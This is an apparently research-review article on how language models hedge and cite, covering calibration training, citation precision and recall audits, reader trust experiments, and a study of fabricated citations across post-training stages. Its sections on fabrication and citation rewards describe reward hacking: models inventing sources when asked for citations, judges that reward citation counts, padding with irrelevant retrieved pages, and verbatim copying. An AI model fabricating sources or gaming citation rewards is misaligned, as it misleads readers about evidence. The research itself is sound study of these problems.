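Accuracy went up, as one might expect when correctness is part of the reward. The multiplier mattered most for transfer to other datasets. Without it, Qwen3-8B's agreement score rose from 0.53 to 0.75 on PopQA, the dataset it trained on, but fell from 0.54 to 0.20 on HaluEval, which tests whether models can detect made-up answers. With the multiplier, it scored at least 0.82 on every dataset.

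These scores are unlikely to come from hedging every answer to the same degree. Liu and colleagues plotted stated confidence against resampled confidence and found a close match at low, middle and high levels, which a model that always gave the same number could not achieve. They also report that Faithful Uncertainty Tuning repeated the same hedges and sentence patterns, especially in long answers, and that agreement scores don't penalize this. Human judges preferred the rewritten hedges for diversity, naturalness, helpfulness and fit with the context in 95% to 98% of comparisons.

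### Rewriting answers afterwards

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, left the answering model unchanged and edited its answers. They wanted hedges to match the chance that an answer is correct, whereas the other two methods mainly aim to match hedges to the model's internal confidence.

The most successful version samples 20 answers and uses the share that have the most common meaning as the confidence. It corrects this number with a curve fitted to questions whose answers are known. If answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right only 70% of the time, 0.9 becomes about 0.7. The program then looks up five phrases that readers take to mean roughly that probability, and an editing model uses them to rewrite the answer.

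This version cut calibration error by 45% to 59% when the curve came from the same dataset as the test questions, and by 30% to 62% when it came from a different one. It did much better than asking models to hedge. Yeh and colleagues also checked whether editing changed the model's answer, using a program that tests whether the original answer still follows from the rewritten one. Rewrites with the phrase list preserved the content about as well as rewrites without it.

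The size of these gains is open to doubt because Yeh and colleagues used three small language models in place of human readers, and used the same models to score both the phrases and the finished answers. They checked the models against human ratings, but the results still partly measure how well the method suits the models that scored it.

The other reason is that blanket hedging, like markers chosen at random, can give a low calibration error without showing which answers are wrong. If a model gets 60% of its answers right but always sounds 95% sure, making every answer sound 60% sure cuts the error from 35 points to zero. Yeh and colleagues found that the confidence readers would perceive in the rewritten answers followed the corrected number fairly closely, so the hedges did vary. But we can't tell from the calibration error alone how much of the gain came from separating right answers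 from wrong ones and how much came from a more cautious tone throughout.

No model in the three papers put the same hedge on everything. This is reassuring but not very surprising, because all three methods set hedges by resampling and none rewards the number of hedges.

### Performed hesitancy

Hedges can also look right without qualifying anything in particular. *Saying More Than They Know*, by Asim Bakhshi, compares 75 essays by language models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) with 75 by human experts and 75 by other human writers. The human texts predate ChatGPT.

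Bakhshi divides expressions of doubt into two kinds. "Genuine" markers, such as "some studies suggest" or "may", limit a claim or tie it to evidence. "Performed" markers are remarks about how complex a matter is or general references to the limits of knowledge. The models' essays had 11.4 performed markers per 100 sentences, about twice as many as the experts' (5.7) and the other writers' (5.8). The models' essays also ended by leaving the question open 24.0% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the experts'.

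The models had fewer genuine markers than the experts (0.242 per sentence against 0.283) but more of the other markers (0.114 against 0.057). A plain count of all the markers would have missed this difference, because the totals are nearly the same (0.356 for the models and 0.340 for the experts).

The comparison is harder to interpret because the models, unlike the human writers, were instructed to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty. Bakhshi thinks the last instruction probably increased the number of genuine markers and reduced performed hesitancy, so the models would normally show even more performed hesitancy. But the instruction could just as well have increased it, since a model that has to mention uncertainty on a topic where it has little may fall back on remarks about complexity. Settling this would require essays written without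 that instruction.

The labels are another weakness. A language model applied them sentence by sentence, and Bakhshi acknowledges that he did not formally check its reliability against human coders. If the labelling model tended to classify "this is a complex issue" as performed when a model wrote it and genuine when an expert did, the labelling would account for part of the gap. Even consistent labels would identify only a type of phrase, not whether the hedge was genuine, because an expert who has tried and failed to answer a question may also call it complex.

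The study also can't show that training caused the difference, because it has no essays from base models. Post-training is a plausible cause, since a judge using a rubric might reward a sentence about complexity as much as a specific doubt. The four models did not differ significantly from one another, which would fit a common cause. But with only 12 to 31 essays from each model, the comparison could have missed quite large differences.

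## Do more citations mean better support, and how do readers judge them?

Citations have an advantage over hedges as evidence of quality because readers can look them up. Counting citations doesn't show whether the sources support the claims, so researchers who check sources measure citation recall and citation precision. Citation recall is the share of an answer's claims that its citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of its citations that support the claims they accompany.

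In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) defined both measures for search engines that write an answer instead of returning a list of links. They require a source for every sentence about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another.

### One answer with five citations

Here is an invented answer about an imaginary lighthouse, with letters for the citations:

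> The lighthouse on Skerra Point first shone in 1871 (A). It is 38 metres tall and stands on granite (B, C). Its last keeper left in 1986, when engineers automated the lamp (D). A storm damaged the gallery in 2019 (E). Visitors can climb the tower in summer.

Suppose source A gives the year 1871. B gives the height but not the rock, and C does the reverse. D reports that engineers automated the lamp in 1986 but doesn't mention a keeper. E is about storm damage to a different lighthouse.

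The citation count is 5. The sources fully support the first two of the five sentences, so recall is 2 ÷ 5 = 40%. For precision, A counts because it supports its whole sentence. B and C count because together they support their whole sentence, though neither does alone. D doesn't count because it supports only part of its sentence and no other source supports the rest. E doesn't count either, so precision is 3 ÷ 5 = 60%.

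Small changes to the answer move the three numbers in different directions:

| Version | Count | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 40% | 60% |
| Delete D and E | 3 | 40% | 100% |
| Add five irrelevant pages | 10 | 40% | 30% |
| Add a page that confirms the summer visits | 6 | 60% | 67% |

The version with the most citations has the worst precision, and its recall is no better than the original's. An extra citation helps only if it supports something that the other sources don't.

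Other researchers use different rules, which can change the scores a lot. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a judge that accepts a citation if the source supports "some key points" of the statement. Source D would pass that test, so precision would rise from 60% to 80% without any change to the answer. *DeepTRACE* (2025) adds citation thoroughness, which is the share of all cases where a source supports a statement that the answer cites. In its worked example, four of seven citations are accurate (57%), but there are ten cases of support, so thoroughness is 40%.

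All of these measures compare the answer with its sources, not with the facts. If source A has the wrong year for the lighthouse, the answer's first sentence is false, but recall is still 40%.

### What audits have found

Liu, Zhang and Liang's audit is now mainly of historical interest. In early 2023 they sent 1,450 queries each to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The queries ranged from ordinary Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Human annotators found that citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers, and that 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence.

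One answer claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first direct image of an exoplanet, and cited a NASA page. According to that page, researchers had used Webb to confirm an exoplanet for the first time, which is a much smaller achievement. The citation is real and on the right subject, so a reader who only glanced at it would probably be satisfied.

Liu and colleagues also found that answers seemed less helpful as precision rose, with a correlation of −0.96. A correlation this strong presumably compares averages for the four services, so it rests on very few points. They attribute it to some services copying text from the pages they cited. Copied text nearly always matches its source, but it may not answer the question.

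Citation accuracy varies widely across recent audits, depending on the system and the test. Deep research agents run many searches and then write a long report with citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports results from FACT, a framework for checking whether a linked page supports the claim. Accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

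*OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three models on unsolved biomedical questions and found much weaker support. Of 4,649 citations to papers that exist, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% were to the wrong paper. With a second judge model, the share of wrong papers was 10.6%. Under Liu, Zhang and Liang's rule, a partly supporting citation counts only if other citations supply the rest, so precision could be between 37% and 84%. How partial support is counted can therefore affect measured precision more than the choice of system does.

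In that audit, the model with the most citations also had the best support. Of DeepSeek-V4's 3,342 real citations, 41.2% fully supported their claims, compared with 29.8% of Qwen3.6's 1,210 and 4.1% of GLM-5.1's 97. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and GLM-5.1's sample is small. *OpenBioRQ* also found no detectable link between citing the wrong paper and whether the answer was otherwise well grounded, so a bad citation may not indicate a bad answer.

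A model can also use a source without citing it. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, partly through conversations users had donated. They found that search results supported most of what the answers said, but a noticeable share of claims came from results the answer didn't cite. These claims lower recall even though the model had a source for them.

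More searching doesn't guarantee more accurate answers either. Amani and colleagues gave four models the same 1,000 prompts and let them decide when to search. GPT-5.3 searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. They then reran the prompts each model had searched for with search turned off, and a judge model scored both sets of answers for factual accuracy on a scale up to 5. Searching raised GPT-5.3's score from 2.81 to 3.50, but Claude's was slightly lower with search (3.29) than without it (3.41). These scores are rough, since the judge came within one point of human ratings only 67% to 77% of the time.

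*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found that support can also get worse when research agents revise their own reports. OpenAI's agent lost an average of 11.2 citations and 7.0 supported claims per report. After Perplexity's Sonar agent reflected on its drafts, 68% of its reports had no citations left.

A sudden drop in citations can therefore be a useful warning of lost support. It is much less clear that an answer with eight citations is better supported than one with five. Testing that would require comparing citation counts with recall across many answers to similar questions, and the average rates from these audits can't replace that comparison.

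### Trust after zero, one or five citations

Most readers don't check citations, so it matters how they respond to unchecked ones. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. They showed each person answers with zero, one or five citations. For some people the citations were the top Google results for the answer, which the researchers called valid. Others got random links taken from earlier participants' questions.

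Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so the first citation raised trust modestly and the next four barely changed it. Ding and colleagues assigned the number of citations at random, which makes this better evidence that citations affect trust than a comparison of answers that happened to have different numbers of citations.

In a regression that controlled for participants' backgrounds, valid citations raised trust by 0.394 points compared with no citations. Random citations lowered trust by 0.268 points compared with valid ones, which left those answers 0.126 points ahead of answers with none. Ding and colleagues present this as evidence that even random citations increase trust. But the group sizes imply a standard error of about 0.11 for that 0.126-point difference, so it could easily be due to chance.

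The penalty for random citations is also hard to explain. Participants saw only a number and had to hover over it to see the web address, which they did for 9.8% of the answers with citations. For the rest, they could not tell a random citation from a valid one. If only the checked answers lost trust, each would have had to lose about 2.7 points to lower the average by 0.268. But checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations.

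Ding and colleagues tested whether people who discovered one bad link stopped trusting the chatbot altogether, and found no drop in trust after a check. Much of the penalty may come from differences between the people in the two groups, which had 87 and 110 members. The regression treats each person's ten ratings as independent, so it overstates how certain such differences are.

People who checked a citation gave lower ratings on average. Ding and colleagues interpret checking as a sign of distrust, which is plausible, but some people may have lost trust because of what they saw. Checking revealed only the page's address, which rarely shows whether the page supports a claim.

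### Votes from the public and from researchers

In other studies, people choose between two answers. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) set up a public website where users could ask anything, see answers from two anonymous models with web search, and vote for the better one. The answers had clickable links. The site collected more than 12,000 votes in seven weeks.

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the same format for questions about scientific literature. Its analysis draws mainly on 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. Both models received the same set of up to 30 passages from papers, and their answers appeared in a standard plain-text format.

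Both studies used a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates how a feature of an answer affects its chance of winning. A coefficient of 0 means no effect. A coefficient of 0.209 means that, between two otherwise equal answers, one that is a standard unit ahead on the feature wins 55% of the time. The results differed sharply:

| Coefficient | Miroyan and colleagues (public) | Zhao and colleagues (researchers) |
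|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting) |
| Contradicting citations | not significant | counted with irrelevant |
| Length of the answer | 0.334 | 0.141 |

On the public site, irrelevant citations were associated with almost as many extra votes as supporting ones. Among the researchers, the number of citations hardly mattered (its coefficient of 0.039 corresponds to winning 51% of the time), and citations that didn't support the answer counted against it. Since supporting and non-supporting citations had opposite effects, they would partly cancel out in a plain count, which may be one reason its coefficient is so small.

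The figures for the public are weaker evidence of poor judgment than they first appear. They come from about 800 conversations in which a language model labelled each citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting, with no category for partial support. Miroyan and colleagues inspected the citations labelled irrelevant and found that some were loosely related to the claim, or that the claim went slightly beyond the source. A user could reasonably find such a source useful. Longer answers also have room for more citations of every kind, and users preferred longer answers, so length may account for part of both coefficients.

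Users tended to prefer answers that cited technical sites such as Stack Overflow, and to vote against answers that cited Wikipedia. In one example, the losing answer to a question about sports news cited Wikipedia, while the winner cited a news outlet with more recent information. Citation count had the largest effect when users wanted an analysis, and no significant effect when they wanted practical guidance.

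### More sources, fewer citations

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes with more controls. Their analysis accounts for each answer's length, how much of its content is missing from the other answer, which model wrote it, and the type of question.

The number of citations in an answer is different from the diversity of its sources. Diversity can be measured by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the answer's citations that go to each source. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2. An answer that cites one paper five times and three others once each has a diversity of about 1.55, because more than half of its eight citations go to a single paper.

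A standard-deviation increase in diversity was associated with a 1.78-point higher chance of winning, and the same increase in the number of citations with a 3.55-point lower chance. The diversity result barely reached statistical significance. Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in a second dataset, ResearchQA, where diversity was associated with an 11.65-point higher chance and extra citations with a 6.47-point lower chance. That dataset has only 169 comparisons, so the sizes of these differences are very uncertain.

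The two results have to be read together, because citing a new paper raises both the count and the diversity of citations. When the count rises but diversity stays the same, the answer is usually citing the same papers again. Researchers may therefore be penalizing mostly repetition, or the clutter of several names after every sentence, rather than citations in general.

Hou and colleagues also had four language models judge the same pairs. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when a feature increases by one standard deviation. Values in parentheses were not statistically significant.

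| Judge | Diversity | Citations | Length | Unique content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.78 | −3.55 | (−1.21) | +4.21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.47 | −2.07 | +10.13 | +11.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.15 | (+1.41) | +11.07 | +13.52 |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.18 | (−0.44) | +9.35 | +18.00 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.04 | −12.82 | (−0.04) | +9.17 |

All four models rewarded diversity more than the researchers did, but they differed on the number of citations. Skywork-Critic, the only one trained specifically to judge answers, penalized extra citations over three times as heavily as the researchers did, while Gemma may have slightly favored them.

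Some ResearchQA answers cite a number that is missing from the reference list, or list a reference that the text never cites. Human judges were about 10 points less likely to prefer an answer with more of these mismatches, but the mismatches had no significant effect on any of the models' judgments.

When Hou and colleagues deliberately damaged reference lists, the models gave the answers lower scores, but not in proportion to the harm. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles lowered an answer's score by between 5.9 and 20.1 points. Incorrect past years reduced scores more than future years, which are obviously impossible. Swapping the web addresses between references lowered scores by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two of the models, even though every reader who followed a link would reach the wrong page.

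### Why the studies disagree

The choice of controls explains at least part of the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues found that citation count had a slightly positive effect, while Hou and colleagues found a negative one, equivalent to roughly −0.15 on the scale of the earlier table. Both used SciArena votes, so the difference is unlikely to come from who judged or how they could check sources. It must come mainly from the analysis, most likely from separating repeated citations from new sources.

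If the same is true of the public, controlling for length, unique content and diversity in the Search Arena votes should shrink the coefficient of 0.209 or turn it negative. The votes are public, but no one has tested this. These controls are less likely to explain why the public seemed to reward irrelevant citations, because controlling for length would probably lower the coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations by similar amounts.

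The number of citations may also have meant something different on the two sites. On Search Arena, each model ran its own searches, so a longer list of sources could indicate that it had read more. One Perplexity model won 63.9% of its contests when set to use more search results and 57.6% with the ordinary setting. On SciArena, both models had the same passages, so extra citations couldn't indicate extra reading. This explanation predicts that citation count would matter much less to the public if both answers came from the same search results, which is also untested.

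Expertise is the most obvious explanation for the penalty on unsupported citations. A researcher may know a cited paper well enough to realize that it doesn't contain the claim. If so, we would expect researchers to penalize irrelevant citations in the Search Arena answers too, at least on subjects they know, and members of the public not to penalize them in the SciArena answers. In the studies here, the two groups judged answers to different questions, so the effect of expertise can't yet be separated from the effect of subject matter.

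Another possibility is that the researchers opened more of the sources. Both groups had access to them, but the votes don't record who opened them. If opening sources explains the penalty, it should come mostly from people who did so. Hiding the links from researchers should then remove the penalty, whereas it should remain if prior knowledge matters more. Ding and colleagues did record checks, and found that once participants had checked random citations, they trusted those answers no more than answers without citations. Checking may therefore remove the benefit of a bad citation, but participants chose which answers to check and may already have been suspicious of them.

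The studies also differ on whether more citations help once an answer has some. Ding and colleagues found no gain from increasing the number from one to five, while Search Arena users favoured longer lists in answers that typically had around six. Search Arena shows two answers side by side, which may draw attention to a difference that readers would miss if they saw only one answer. Researchers could test this by showing people Ding and colleagues' answers in pairs, one with a single citation and the other with five.

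The language models in Hou and colleagues' study couldn't open any sources, which may be why swapped addresses affected their judgments so little. Giving them the cited passages should make them penalize unsupported claims more consistently. Hou and colleagues recommend something similar but didn't test it. But lack of access can't explain why the models disagreed with one another, because all four saw the same text. The disagreements more likely come from how developers trained the models, so a developer who uses a model's preferences as a reward may encourage or discourage citations without intending to.

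## What happens to citations when models are trained or asked to supply them?

In 2023 William Walters and Esther Isabelle Wilder found that 55% of the citations GPT-3.5 supplied, and 18% of GPT-4's, were to works that didn't exist. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the fakes often combined real authors' names with made-up titles, which makes them hard to spot. The usual explanation is that a model with no information about a suitable source generates something that looks like one. Naboulsi tested a different explanation, that models learn to invent sources in post-training because well-sourced answers earn higher ratings and few raters check the sources.

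### 900 questions and four prompts

Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any answers. The 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic research and medical research. A third concern well-known works, such as Supreme Court decisions that at least 100 later sources cite. Another third concern real but obscure works with 2 to 49 citations. The rest concern works that don't exist, so any citation in reply must be wrong.

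The obscure questions were meant to separate the two explanations. A model is unlikely to know the right source for either an obscure question or an unanswerable one, so if lack of knowledge alone explained fabrication, the model should behave much the same on both. Naboulsi expected that if post-training rewards invention, fabrication would rise most on the obscure questions, where the incentive to invent a source is strongest.

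The models came from three open families: OLMo 2 13B, Tülu 3 8B and Tülu 3 70B. Each family has four checkpoints, which are versions saved at successive points in training: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after preference optimization, and the final release. All 12 checkpoints answered every question under four prompts, for a total of 43,200 answers:

- the question alone;
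- the question plus a request for at least two academic citations;
- the question plus an instruction to admit uncertainty rather than guess at a source;
- the question plus a request for at least three detailed paragraphs, with no mention of sources.

The request for three paragraphs controls for length, since a model asked for sources might invent more of them just by writing more. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was fake, and an answer without citations counted as clean.

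### What a request for citations does

Asking for citations raised the estimated share of fabricated answers from 34% to 74% in the post-trained models. In the three base models it fell from 9% to 1%. (These estimates come from a statistical model that weights the question types equally. The raw shares were 40% and 69% for post-trained models, and 16% and 3% for base models.)

The base models rarely cite at all, and when asked for citations they mostly stopped, so their results are not evidence of care. Naboulsi later added a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B. Unlike the other three, its raw share rose from 48% to 72%, much like that of a post-trained model, and the reason is unknown. With this model and two more post-trained ones included, the share for post-trained models rose from 35% to 75%, almost the same rise as before.

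Length explains only part of this. Post-trained models fabricated citations in about 45% of answers to the three-paragraph prompt, compared with 74% for the citation prompt. But the three-paragraph prompt doesn't control for the number of citations. Across all models, answers averaged 1.48 citations when the prompt asked for them and 0.97 when it asked for length, and each extra citation is another chance of a fake. If each answer has one citation and 34% of citations are fake, then 34% of answers contain a fake. With two citations per answer and the same rate of fakes, 1 − 0.66² = 56% of answers contain at least one. More than half of the rise from 34% to 74% could therefore occur without any increase in the share of citations that are fake.

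Naboulsi's own adjustment for citation count is consistent with this. In the enlarged set of 15 models, the request multiplied the odds of fabrication by a factor 6.75 times as large in post-trained models as in base models. Holding citation count fixed reduced this ratio to 2.28.

The effect also depended on the question. These are the raw shares of fabricated answers for the original 12 models together:

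| Type of question | Question alone | Asked for citations | Told to admit uncertainty | Asked for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 16% | 45% | 11% | 14% |
| Obscure | 29% | 51% | 8% | 30% |
| Unanswerable | 55% | 61% | 14% | 68% |

Asking for two citations increased fabrication most on well-known questions, where a model is most likely to be able to cite a real source. This is probably because a model may be able to cite the famous paper the question is about but still have to supply a second reference. On unanswerable questions, asking for a longer answer led to more fabrication than asking for citations did.

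Adding one sentence that told models to admit uncertainty reduced fabrication on unanswerable questions from 55% to 14%. It also reduced the share of all answers with any citation from 68% to 32%, so the models probably withheld some real sources too.

### More citations or worse ones?

Fabrication rose steeply with training in all three families. The table gives the share of fabricated answers over all four prompts:

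| Family | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 3% | 34% | 49% | 49% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 9% | 36% | 51% | 53% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 9% | 29% | 41% | 41% |

Between 60% and 68% of each family's total rise had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimization added another 12 to 16 points, and the last stage of training changed almost nothing.

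Over the same stages, models began to cite far more often. OLMo 2 gave at least one citation in 5% of its answers as a base model and in 76% as a finished one. The share of citing answers that included a fake can be estimated by dividing the share of all answers with fabricated citations by the share with any citations. It went from 62% to 63% for OLMo 2 and stayed at 48% for Tülu 3 70B. It rose clearly only for the smallest model, Tülu 3 8B, from 44% to 65%. The comparison is rough because base models gave so few citations, but for two of the three models, post-training seems to have increased how often the model cited while leaving the share of citing answers with a fake about the same.

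Fabrication rose about as steeply on well-known questions as on obscure ones, contrary to the prediction that it would rise more on obscure ones. On obscure questions, it rose from about 5% in base models to 57% in final releases. The evidence against the prediction was weak at first, because Naboulsi had run only 12 of the 23 planned checkpoints, which gave a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Adding three models raised that chance to 83%, but the predicted pattern was still absent, and the estimate now leaned slightly the other way.

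When models were given only the question, they fabricated citations more often for obscure questions than for well-known ones. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* describes earlier work that also found more fabrication on less familiar topics. Post-training raised the fabrication rate for both kinds of question but didn't widen the gap between them.

### A judge that counts

Naboulsi also tested whether an evaluator that never looks up a source would favour the models that fabricate more. The evaluator was a simple statistical model given four features of each answer: the number of citations, whether their format was standard, and how plausible the author names and the journal names looked. Naboulsi trained it on Tülu 3 answers, half of them from post-trained models, then gave it 3,600 pairs of OLMo 2 answers. Each pair had one answer from the base model and one from the final release, and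 the evaluator chose the final release's answer 86% of the time.

Almost all of this preference came from the number of citations. In the 904 pairs where both answers had the same number, the post-trained answer's win rate was 52%, counting 856 ties as half. In the other 2,696 pairs, the judge therefore chose the post-trained answer about 97% of the time. Format and plausible-looking names added very little.

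This shows that a naive count would reward the model that fabricates more, but it is poor evidence that real reward models count citations. The judge was apparently trained to distinguish post-trained answers from base ones, so it was bound to pick up any feature that separates them, and citation count does so easily. The language models that Hou and colleagues tested as judges gave conflicting verdicts on whether extra citations were good or bad.

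### How reliable are the labels?

The 40,840 citations were too many to check by hand, so Naboulsi's program first looked them up in databases of papers and court decisions, which confirmed only 22%. A language model with web search then judged the rest. A real work cited with the wrong year still counted as real, but a real title listed with another paper's authors counted as fabricated.

Adding the judge to the database check raised agreement with Naboulsi's hand labels from 46% to 96% on a sample of 50 citations. But 88% of those citations were real, so always answering "real" would have scored 88%. On a harder sample of 150, with more fakes, agreement was 72%, compared with 55% for always answering "real". Naboulsi did all the labelling, so we can't tell how often another person would have disagreed.

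The harder sample also showed that the databases had wrongly confirmed some citations, since only 12 of the 20 checked were real. Naboulsi had the judge re-examine 6,852 database-confirmed citations, and it called 27% of them fabricated. The figures above include this correction. Without it, asking for citations raised fabrication in post-trained models from 32% to 57%, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. When the judge called a citation fabricated, it was right in 48 of 60 cases. Answers with more citations are more likely to include a real one that the judge wrongly calls fabricated, which could exaggerate the effect of asking for citations.

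The judge's standards also shifted during the work. It labelled 37% of the first 16,500 citations fabricated, but 49% of the next 7,500, when it more often gave verdicts without searching. Later it searched as much as before, but the share was still 50%. The mix of citations had hardly changed, so the increase must have come from a change in the judge. This would distort the comparison between prompts only if the shift affected some prompts more than others. Naboulsi had the judge repeat 500 of its early verdicts and found no sign that it did. However, the check included only about 62 citations per prompt in each period, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

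The study measured only one part of grounding, whether the cited work exists. The judge had instructions to ignore whether the work supports the claim, so a real paper cited for something it doesn't contain passed.

### Reward hacking or following instructions?

Naboulsi's answer to whether fake citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models fabricate more citations, especially when asked for sources, and a judge that only counted citations would rate their answers higher. All of this is consistent with reward hacking.

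Ordinary instruction-following could produce the same results, since a model trained to follow instructions will supply two citations when a user asks for two. The models in the study had no search tool, so they wrote citations from memory, and some would be fake even if no reward had ever favoured citations. The length-matched control can't rule this out, because a model can write three paragraphs without citing anything.

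The timing of the rise fits instruction-following better than reward hacking. Most of the increase came with supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward, although a preference for well-sourced answers could still have influenced which examples developers chose. A further 12 to 16 points came with preference optimization, where such a preference could act directly. Reward hacking may therefore have contributed, but it is unlikely to be the main cause in these model families.

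Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on Tülu 3 8B's internal activations, using about 2,300 of its citations. On citations from other questions, the classifier distinguished fakes from real works with an AUC of 0.89. A similar classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. So the model's activations contain information about which citations are fake, but this doesn't show that the model knows it is inventing them or could use this information to stop.

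To test whether a reward causes fabrication, researchers would have to change the reward during training and measure the effect. Several research groups have trained models with explicit rewards for citations, but mostly to improve the models rather than to answer this question.

### Rewards for correct sources

There are signs that recent training has made models cite more in general. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen on research-level mathematics and found that the 2026 models cited far more than the 2025 ones. The number of fabricated references per answer rose in all four pairs of models, and several-fold in three of them, even where the share of fabricated references did not rise. The paper suggests that developers rewarded models for citing search results, and that the habit persisted in this test, where the models had no internet access. It presents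 this as a hypothesis because the newer models differ from the older ones in many other ways.

The safest citation rewards are for tasks where the researchers already know the right sources. *RAG-RL* (2025) gives a model a set of passages and computes

citation reward = 5 × (share of relevant passages cited) − 2 × (number of wrong citations)

If two passages are relevant, citing both scores 5 points. Citing both plus three irrelevant ones scores 5 − 6 = −1, so padding lowers the score. The formula also determines how sure the model should be before it cites. With two relevant passages, a correct citation adds 2.5 points and a wrong one subtracts 2, so citing raises the expected score if the chance of being right is above 44%. With four relevant passages, a correct citation adds only 1.25 points, and the threshold rises to 62%.

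*Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) uses a similar scheme, giving 5 points for a correct citation and −5 for a wrong one. The largest penalty, with a weight of 10, is for citing a passage number that doesn't exist, such as "[7]" when the model received five passages. A program can detect this by comparing the cited number with the number of passages.

Another option is to make it impossible for the model to invent a source. In *ATTRICITE* (2026), a small model reads a passage from a paper with the citation removed and searches for the missing source. It can choose only from the papers its searches return, so every choice is a real, indexed work. The model can still choose an unsuitable paper, and it earns the reward only for finding the one the original author cited, even if another would support the passage equally well.

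### Rewards for presence and rewards for support

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write long research answers to open questions, such as "What are the side effects of this drug?", for which nobody knows the right sources in advance. The model was rewarded both for including citations and for citing sources that supported its claims.

The reward for including a citation is part of a score for correct formatting. An answer gets 0.3 points if it contains at least one correctly formatted citation, whatever the source. The reward gives the model no reason to add more than one. The model soon earned the full formatting score on every answer, after which the score had little further effect.

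The reward for support needs a judge. Another language model rates each claim's sources for support (1, 0.5 or 0) and relevance (1 or 0), and the program combines the two ratings into an F1 score. The final reward is 0.6 times the average F1 plus 0.4 times the share of cited source labels that match something the model retrieved. *DEEPRUBRIC* uses the same weights. For an answer in which every claim needs a source, the formula gives:

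| Citations in the answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Every claim fully supported | 1.0 |
| Every claim partly supported | 0.8 |
| Retrieved sources, but all irrelevant | 0.4 |
| Invented source labels | 0 |
| No citations | 0 |

Inventing a source therefore earns nothing, but attaching an irrelevant page from the search results earns 0.4 more than leaving a claim without a source. In effect, this part of the formula still rewards having any retrieved source, relevant or not. The judge also sees all the sources for a claim joined together, so an irrelevant page next to a good one may not lower the score. Partial support earns 80% of the maximum, and even "full" support can be a loose standard, since the judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* applies that label when a source supports most of the information in a statement.

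Despite these gaps, the model's citations improved during reinforcement learning. On a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, citation precision rose from 65% to 91% and recall from 52% to 72%.

The citation reward may have contributed little to the model's good citations. Shao and colleagues copied the model after 650 training steps, then continued training one copy with the reward and the other without it. After 1,300 steps, the scores on this benchmark were 86.4 with the reward and 86.7 without it. Citation precision and recall make up half of that score, so a large drop in either would probably have been visible. The main reward, based on rubrics that another model wrote after searching the web, seems to have been enough to maintain good citations. But both copies had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, so the test can't show what would have happened without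 it from the start.

The same benchmark allows a rough test of citation counts on systems with very different training. Citation density here is the number of citations divided by the length of the answer, with DR Tulu set to 1:

| System | Citations per answer | Citation density | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 61.2 | 1.5 | 92% | 81% |
| DR Tulu | 35.8 | 1.0 | 91% | 72% |
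| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 0.65 | 77% | 43% |
| GPT-5 with search | 28.1 | 0.63 | 68% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 8.6 | 0.35 | 69% | 29% |

The number of citations is a misleading guide to recall, since OpenAI's system gives the most citations but comes fourth on recall. Citation density ranks the systems in almost the same order as recall does, which makes sense because an answer can't support most of its claims without citing something for most of them. The comparison covers only five systems and may favour DR Tulu, which cites specific snippets while most commercial systems link to whole pages. Still, density can evidently remain informative after training with citation rewards, at least when those rewards depend largely on whether the sources support the claims. A model rewarded for density alone could easily increase it without improving recall, by citing irrelevant pages.

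### Side effects

Rewarding precision encourages copying, which made some of the 2023 search engines precise but unhelpful. Shao and colleagues give word-for-word copying from sources as an example of reward hacking. To counter it, they update the rubrics during training. A language model compares several of the trained model's answers and writes new criteria to penalize the faults it finds in the next round of training. This depends on the language model detecting the fault.

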